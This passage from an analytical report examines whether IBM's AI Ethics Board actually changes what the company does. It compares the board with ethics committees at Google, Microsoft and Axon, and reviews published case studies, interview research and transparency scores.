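If the two projects are the same, IBM's point about video may be weaker. According to Liberty Investigates' *Police expand use of facial recognition apps*, the ministry discussed with police forces whether the matching project could support an app that lets officers check a person's face on the spot, using only a photograph. The ministry said it had no plans to introduce the app nationally. In November 2026, it promised new laws on police facial recognition and an independent watchdog (Home Office, *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology*, 2026).

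It is not known whether the AI Ethics Board reviewed the contract. Under the process Rossi describes, the team bidding for it should have gone to a focal point, and a police face-matching system would be an obvious case to refer to the full board. IBM could have answered its critics by saying that the board had reviewed the contract and set conditions on it, but Mufti's published statement mentions neither.

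## Do outside studies show that such boards change what companies do?

Outside evidence shows that ethics committees in technology companies sometimes stop projects, even lucrative ones. It does not show how often this happens, or whether having a committee makes a company behave better. The published accounts of the two case studies of IBM explain how the board is organised but report no measurement of its effect.

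### Two case studies of IBM

The World Economic Forum and Santa Clara University's Markkula Center published the better-known study in 2021, as part of a Forum project on the responsible use of technology. According to Green and Lim, the project's case studies feature organisations that "have made meaningful contributions and progress in technology ethics". The first case study covered Microsoft and the second covered IBM. Because the series selects companies for their progress, it is unlikely to include companies whose boards failed, so it cannot show whether ethics boards usually succeed.

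The study was also meant to help companies. The Markkula Center for Applied Ethics titled its announcement *Ethics Center, WEF Help Firms Operationalize Ethics in Technology*. The World Economic Forum hoped the study would promote "discussion and evaluation" of IBM's methods, which suggests that the study left much of the evaluation to readers.

Green and Lim do not explain in their summary how the team gathered its evidence, whom it interviewed or whether it saw any of the board's case files. They cite IBM as the source for a timeline of its ethics work. They praise IBM for training its staff, giving focal points official roles, joining outside initiatives and releasing five free software toolkits, one of which offers 70 measures of fairness and 10 methods for reducing bias. The summary does not identify a contract that IBM refused or a product that it changed as a result of these efforts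 to promote ethics. Ganapini mentions one change, IBM's rethinking of facial recognition, but the board's part in that is uncertain. Green and Lim write that, for companies that adopt such practices, "there might be ways to measure their successes and failures" over time.

IBM and the Forum already worked together. Green and Lim disclosed that IBM took part in the Forum's Global AI Council, its Global AI Action Alliance and another of its councils on AI, and they counted this in IBM's favour. They also praised IBM's partnership with the Notre Dame Technology Ethics Lab. The lab then recommended the case study as "independent" in its *Recommended Reading*, and IBM cited the study as recognition that it was "an AI ethics leader". The study is therefore best read as a sympathetic description, though none of this proves that anyone softened the findings.

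Gartner's 2023 case study has a similar limitation. IBM offers the full text to people who register, and says it discusses how to set up a framework that makes ethical concerns easier to detect and manage. Gartner's point about what legal teams and review boards cannot see is a good reason to have focal points. Testing whether focal points catch more problems would require comparing projects before and after IBM introduced them, or comparing IBM with a similar company that has none.

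### Refusals at Google and Microsoft

The 2021 Reuters story that Claims Journal reprinted is better evidence of an effect, because it describes specific decisions. In September 2020 a financial services company wanted Google Cloud to build an AI system to assess people's creditworthiness. Google's cloud unit expected such systems to become a market worth billions of dollars a year and wanted a foothold in it.

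Google Cloud's ethics committee, about 20 managers, social scientists and engineers, voted unanimously against the project that October. The system would have had to learn from past data, so it might have repeated past discrimination against people of colour and other marginalised groups. The committee had rejected three similar proposals over the previous year. This time it also ruled out all deals related to creditworthiness until Google could resolve the problem.

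Microsoft's panel reached a compromise over the company's software for reproducing a person's voice from a short sample. The software might restore speech to people with impairments, but it could also help someone fake a politician's words. The panel debated it for more than two years and consulted Microsoft's president, Brad Smith. In February 2021 it allowed the full release on several conditions, including checks that people had consented to having their voices copied.

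Google's decision is stronger evidence that such boards change what companies do than the IBM board's refusal to adapt facial recognition for fever detection. IBM had already withdrawn its "Detect Faces" tool from outside developers in September 2019, as Rivero reported, while Google's unit was trying to enter a growing market. Google's committee also turned its refusal into a rule for later deals, but Reuters reported no such rule at IBM.

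Even so, the refusals leave the effect of such boards uncertain. Reuters relied on interviews with the companies' ethics chiefs, who could choose which decisions to describe. Google's lawyers might have stopped the credit project anyway, since many countries prohibit discrimination in lending. The client may have bought a similar system elsewhere. The committee also told the sales team that Google Cloud hoped to develop credit products someday, so its refusal was closer to a postponement.

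### The argument over internal boards

Rights activists told Reuters that companies should not make such decisions alone. They argued that internal committees cannot be truly independent and that competition limits what they disclose. Jascha Galaski of the Civil Liberties Union for Europe favoured external oversight, saying that transparent and independent company committees might be better than any other solution but that he did not think them realistic.

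Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman from Illinois, said that a company asked to give up profits for the good of society will point to its shareholders and competitors, so the law has to bind competitors too. The companies replied that they would welcome clear regulation and that acting responsibly was in their financial interest. Foster's point is hard to answer when a harmful product is profitable and the harm falls on people who are not customers.

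The charge of ethics washing goes further because it concerns a company's motives. IBM's research institute found some evidence of a gap between principles and practice when it surveyed 1,200 executives in 22 countries in 2021 (AIwire, 2022). Fewer than 20% strongly agreed that their organisation's conduct on AI ethics matched or exceeded its stated principles (Government Technology). That figure covers companies in general, so it cannot show whether those with ethics boards did better.

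The best argument for an internal board is that its members learn about projects early, while they are still easy to change. Schuett, Reuel and Carlier (2023), in *How to design an AI ethics board*, agree that insiders get information more easily and understand a company's culture better. They also warn that management can disband an internal board, that its members have less protection if they recommend something unpopular, and that it depends on good relations with the people it may need to oppose. Early knowledge is therefore most useful when senior managers already want to hear about problems.

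IBM has another interest in the board's reputation, because it sells software and advice for governing AI. Ritika Gunnar, the general manager of product management for data and AI software, was on the board in 2024. In the five-year report, she promotes watsonx.governance, and the report's reading list links to that product and to IBM's consulting service. IBM also calls its internal governance programme a "living lab" for its products.

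IBM's business of selling AI governance could make the board stricter, since a scandal over IBM's own AI would embarrass the company. It also gives IBM a reason to advertise the board's successes and keep quiet about its mistakes.

### Boards with outside members can fail too

Google announced an external advisory council on advanced technology in 2019. Its eight members were to meet four times a year and publish a summary of their discussions. Google employees petitioned against two appointments, and another member, Alessandro Acquisti, resigned publicly in protest at how Google had set up the council. Google shut it down a week after announcing it. Schuett and colleagues attribute the failure partly to the choice of members, and suggest that companies use a special committee to choose the first members.

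The ethics board at Axon, the American maker of Tasers and police body cameras, lasted three years. It had 11 members, held two official meetings a year and published two annual reports. In June 2022 nine members resigned after Axon announced plans for Taser-equipped drones in schools without consulting the board, which was independent but had no power to require consultation.

IBM's board would be harder to bypass in this way, because its members run the divisions that would develop and sell such a product. But the public learned from the resignations at Axon that something had gone wrong. IBM board members who lost an argument over a contract could alert the public only by openly opposing their employer, probably at some risk to their careers. An internal board can therefore fail without anyone outside noticing, so the fact that IBM's board has lasted several years is weak evidence that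 it works.

### Five questions about the board's design

Schuett and colleagues set out five questions a company should answer when it designs an ethics board. They wrote mainly for developers of the most advanced AI and did not test which designs work best, but their list is useful for finding gaps in IBM's arrangements.

Schuett and colleagues suggest six possible roles for an AI ethics board. IBM's board clearly performs two of them, interpreting the company's principles and assessing risky projects. It also reviews the Granite language models before release, according to IBM's answers in the *IBM Transparency Report* from Stanford University's Center for Research on Foundation Models. The board contributes to wider risk management through the AI Baseline. IBM's five-year report does not describe it as advising the company's directors, the fifth role. The sixth is receiving whistleblowers'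 reports, which IBM directs to its general channels for employee concerns. An employee who thinks a focal point wrongly approved a project may therefore have no direct route to the board.

*What is its legal structure?* The board is part of IBM, so it has no contract to enforce against the company. Meta's Oversight Board, which rules on content on Facebook and Instagram, works through a separate company funded by a trust. In 2023 Schuett and colleagues considered Meta's board the only ethics board whose decisions were binding in practice. IBM's board can still stop a sale, but only while senior management wants business units to obey it.

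IBM's board has about 20 members, as many as Microsoft's AI ethics committee, and the mix of technical and legal knowledge that Schuett and colleagues recommend. Senior members find it easier to influence decisions, but they also have divisions to run, which limits the time they can spend on a case. Schuett and colleagues argue that a company should not be able to remove members because it dislikes their decisions. IBM does not explain in its five-year report who appoints or removes members, or how long they serve.

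IBM has not described its board's voting rules, which can be important. If a board can act only when most of its members attend, for example, a few busy executives could leave it unable to refuse anything by missing a meeting. Schuett and colleagues also say that members with a conflict of interest must abstain, but Rossi mentioned no such rule at IBM.

Schuett and colleagues report that Meta's Oversight Board has a budget of $20 million a year. IBM's five-year report gives no budget for its board, though the board can draw on a project office, focal points and the company's researchers. The board's main weakness is probably that much of its information comes from the business unit that wants the deal. Schuett and colleagues advise boards to check important facts against several sources, such as internal auditors and outside experts. IBM works with outside scholars at Notre Dame, but its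 report describes their work as applied research and doesn't mention them checking the board's cases.

### What people who work with review boards report

Hadley, Blatecky and Comfort (2024) studied whether such boards work in practice in *Investigating Algorithm Review Boards for Organizational Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance*. Between July and September 2023, they interviewed 17 people who worked with AI or data science in companies, government, universities and nonprofit organisations. They chose people with practical experience over leaders and marketing staff.

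Eight of the 17 had a board or committee that reviewed algorithms. Five interviewees said theirs could decide whether a project went ahead. Only one of the eight boards was in the technology sector, and it did not have that power.

Nearly all the interviewees struggled to define success. Four tracked figures such as the number of reviews or approvals, but nobody could say what number would count as good. Two wanted to track the mistakes that reviewers caught. That would be a better measure, but it would miss any bad projects that a good board deterred teams from proposing.

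Money was the most common obstacle. Thirteen of the 17 interviewees described tension between responsible AI and profit, and seven said that people saw governance as costing the organisation money because it slowed development. Three feared that ethics roles would be vulnerable in an economic downturn. Four mentioned the risk that a company would use governance as marketing.

Hadley and colleagues concluded that review boards were among the more effective approaches. They based this on the opinions of a small group of people, many of whom had a professional interest in responsible AI. They did not compare the products of organisations with and without boards.

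Interviewees most often linked success to integration with existing governance (ten of them) and support from leaders (six). IBM has the first, since it built its AI programme on its privacy programme. It has the second at least formally, since the company's most senior leaders oversee the board.

IBM's reviews seem less comprehensive than those of the two finance boards in the study, which reviewed every model and adjusted the depth of the review to the risk. At IBM, according to the company's summary of Gartner's study, an assessment starts when someone identifies an ethical issue. One finance interviewee said that low-risk approvals could be almost instant, so reviewing everything need not slow a company down much.

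### What IBM's scores measure

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 AI developers on 100 indicators of how much they disclose about their models. IBM scored 95, the highest mark in the index's history, against an average of about 41. It disclosed six things that no other company did. Its published answers include an estimated cost of $10 million for developing one Granite model.

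The index gives companies points for disclosing information, regardless of its content. One indicator covers whether a body reviews important issues before a model's release. IBM earned the point by naming the AI Ethics Board, but under the scoring rules it would also have earned it by stating that it had no such body.

Wan and colleagues found that companies scored considerably higher if they prepared their own transparency reports and worked closely with the index's researchers. Companies that sell mainly to other businesses also did better, perhaps because their customers ask for such information. IBM's score rose from 64 in 2024, according to Nemko Digital's *The transparency divergence in AI*. The board existed in both years, so its existence alone cannot explain the rise. The index's researchers also revised the indicators between the two years.

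IBM promotes the result in IBM Research's *How IBM Granite became a leader in responsible AI*, which points out that the company beat the next-best developer by 23 points. Granite is also certified under ISO 42001, an international standard for managing AI that IBM describes as covering policies, practices and safeguards. Such a certificate is evidence of an orderly process, but it does not show whether the board made the right decision about a particular client.

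In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) scored 16 AI companies on eight commitments made in 2023 and 2024. They turned the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators and checked them against documents that the companies had published by the end of 2024. IBM scored 53.3%, which was about the average but the best result among the eight companies that signed in September 2023. OpenAI came first with 83.3% but was only in the middle group of the transparency index, so a company's rank depends heavily on what researchers decide to count.

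IBM scored zero for protecting model weights, the numbers that a model learns in training. The commitment covered proprietary and unreleased weights, and IBM gives away the weights of its Granite models, so the zero may be a poor measure of its security. IBM also scored zero for empowering its trust and safety teams. Only Google and Inflection earned that point, which required a company to identify such a team and show that it had enough resources or authority. Wang and colleagues may not have regarded the board as a trust and safety team, or may not have found enough about its powers. A zero meant only that they had not found sufficient public evidence.

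IBM's terms for using Granite on its own platform forbid mass surveillance and racial profiling, two of the uses that Krishna opposed in his 2020 letter. In its answers to the transparency index, IBM said it enforces its rules through self-reporting of high-risk activity and suspension after violations. It lost a point because it publishes no figures on enforcement. IBM also does not monitor what customers enter into the models or what the models produce, which protects customers' privacy but makes it hard for IBM to notice when one of them breaks the rules. Anyone can also download Granite under an open-source licence that does not restrict its use.
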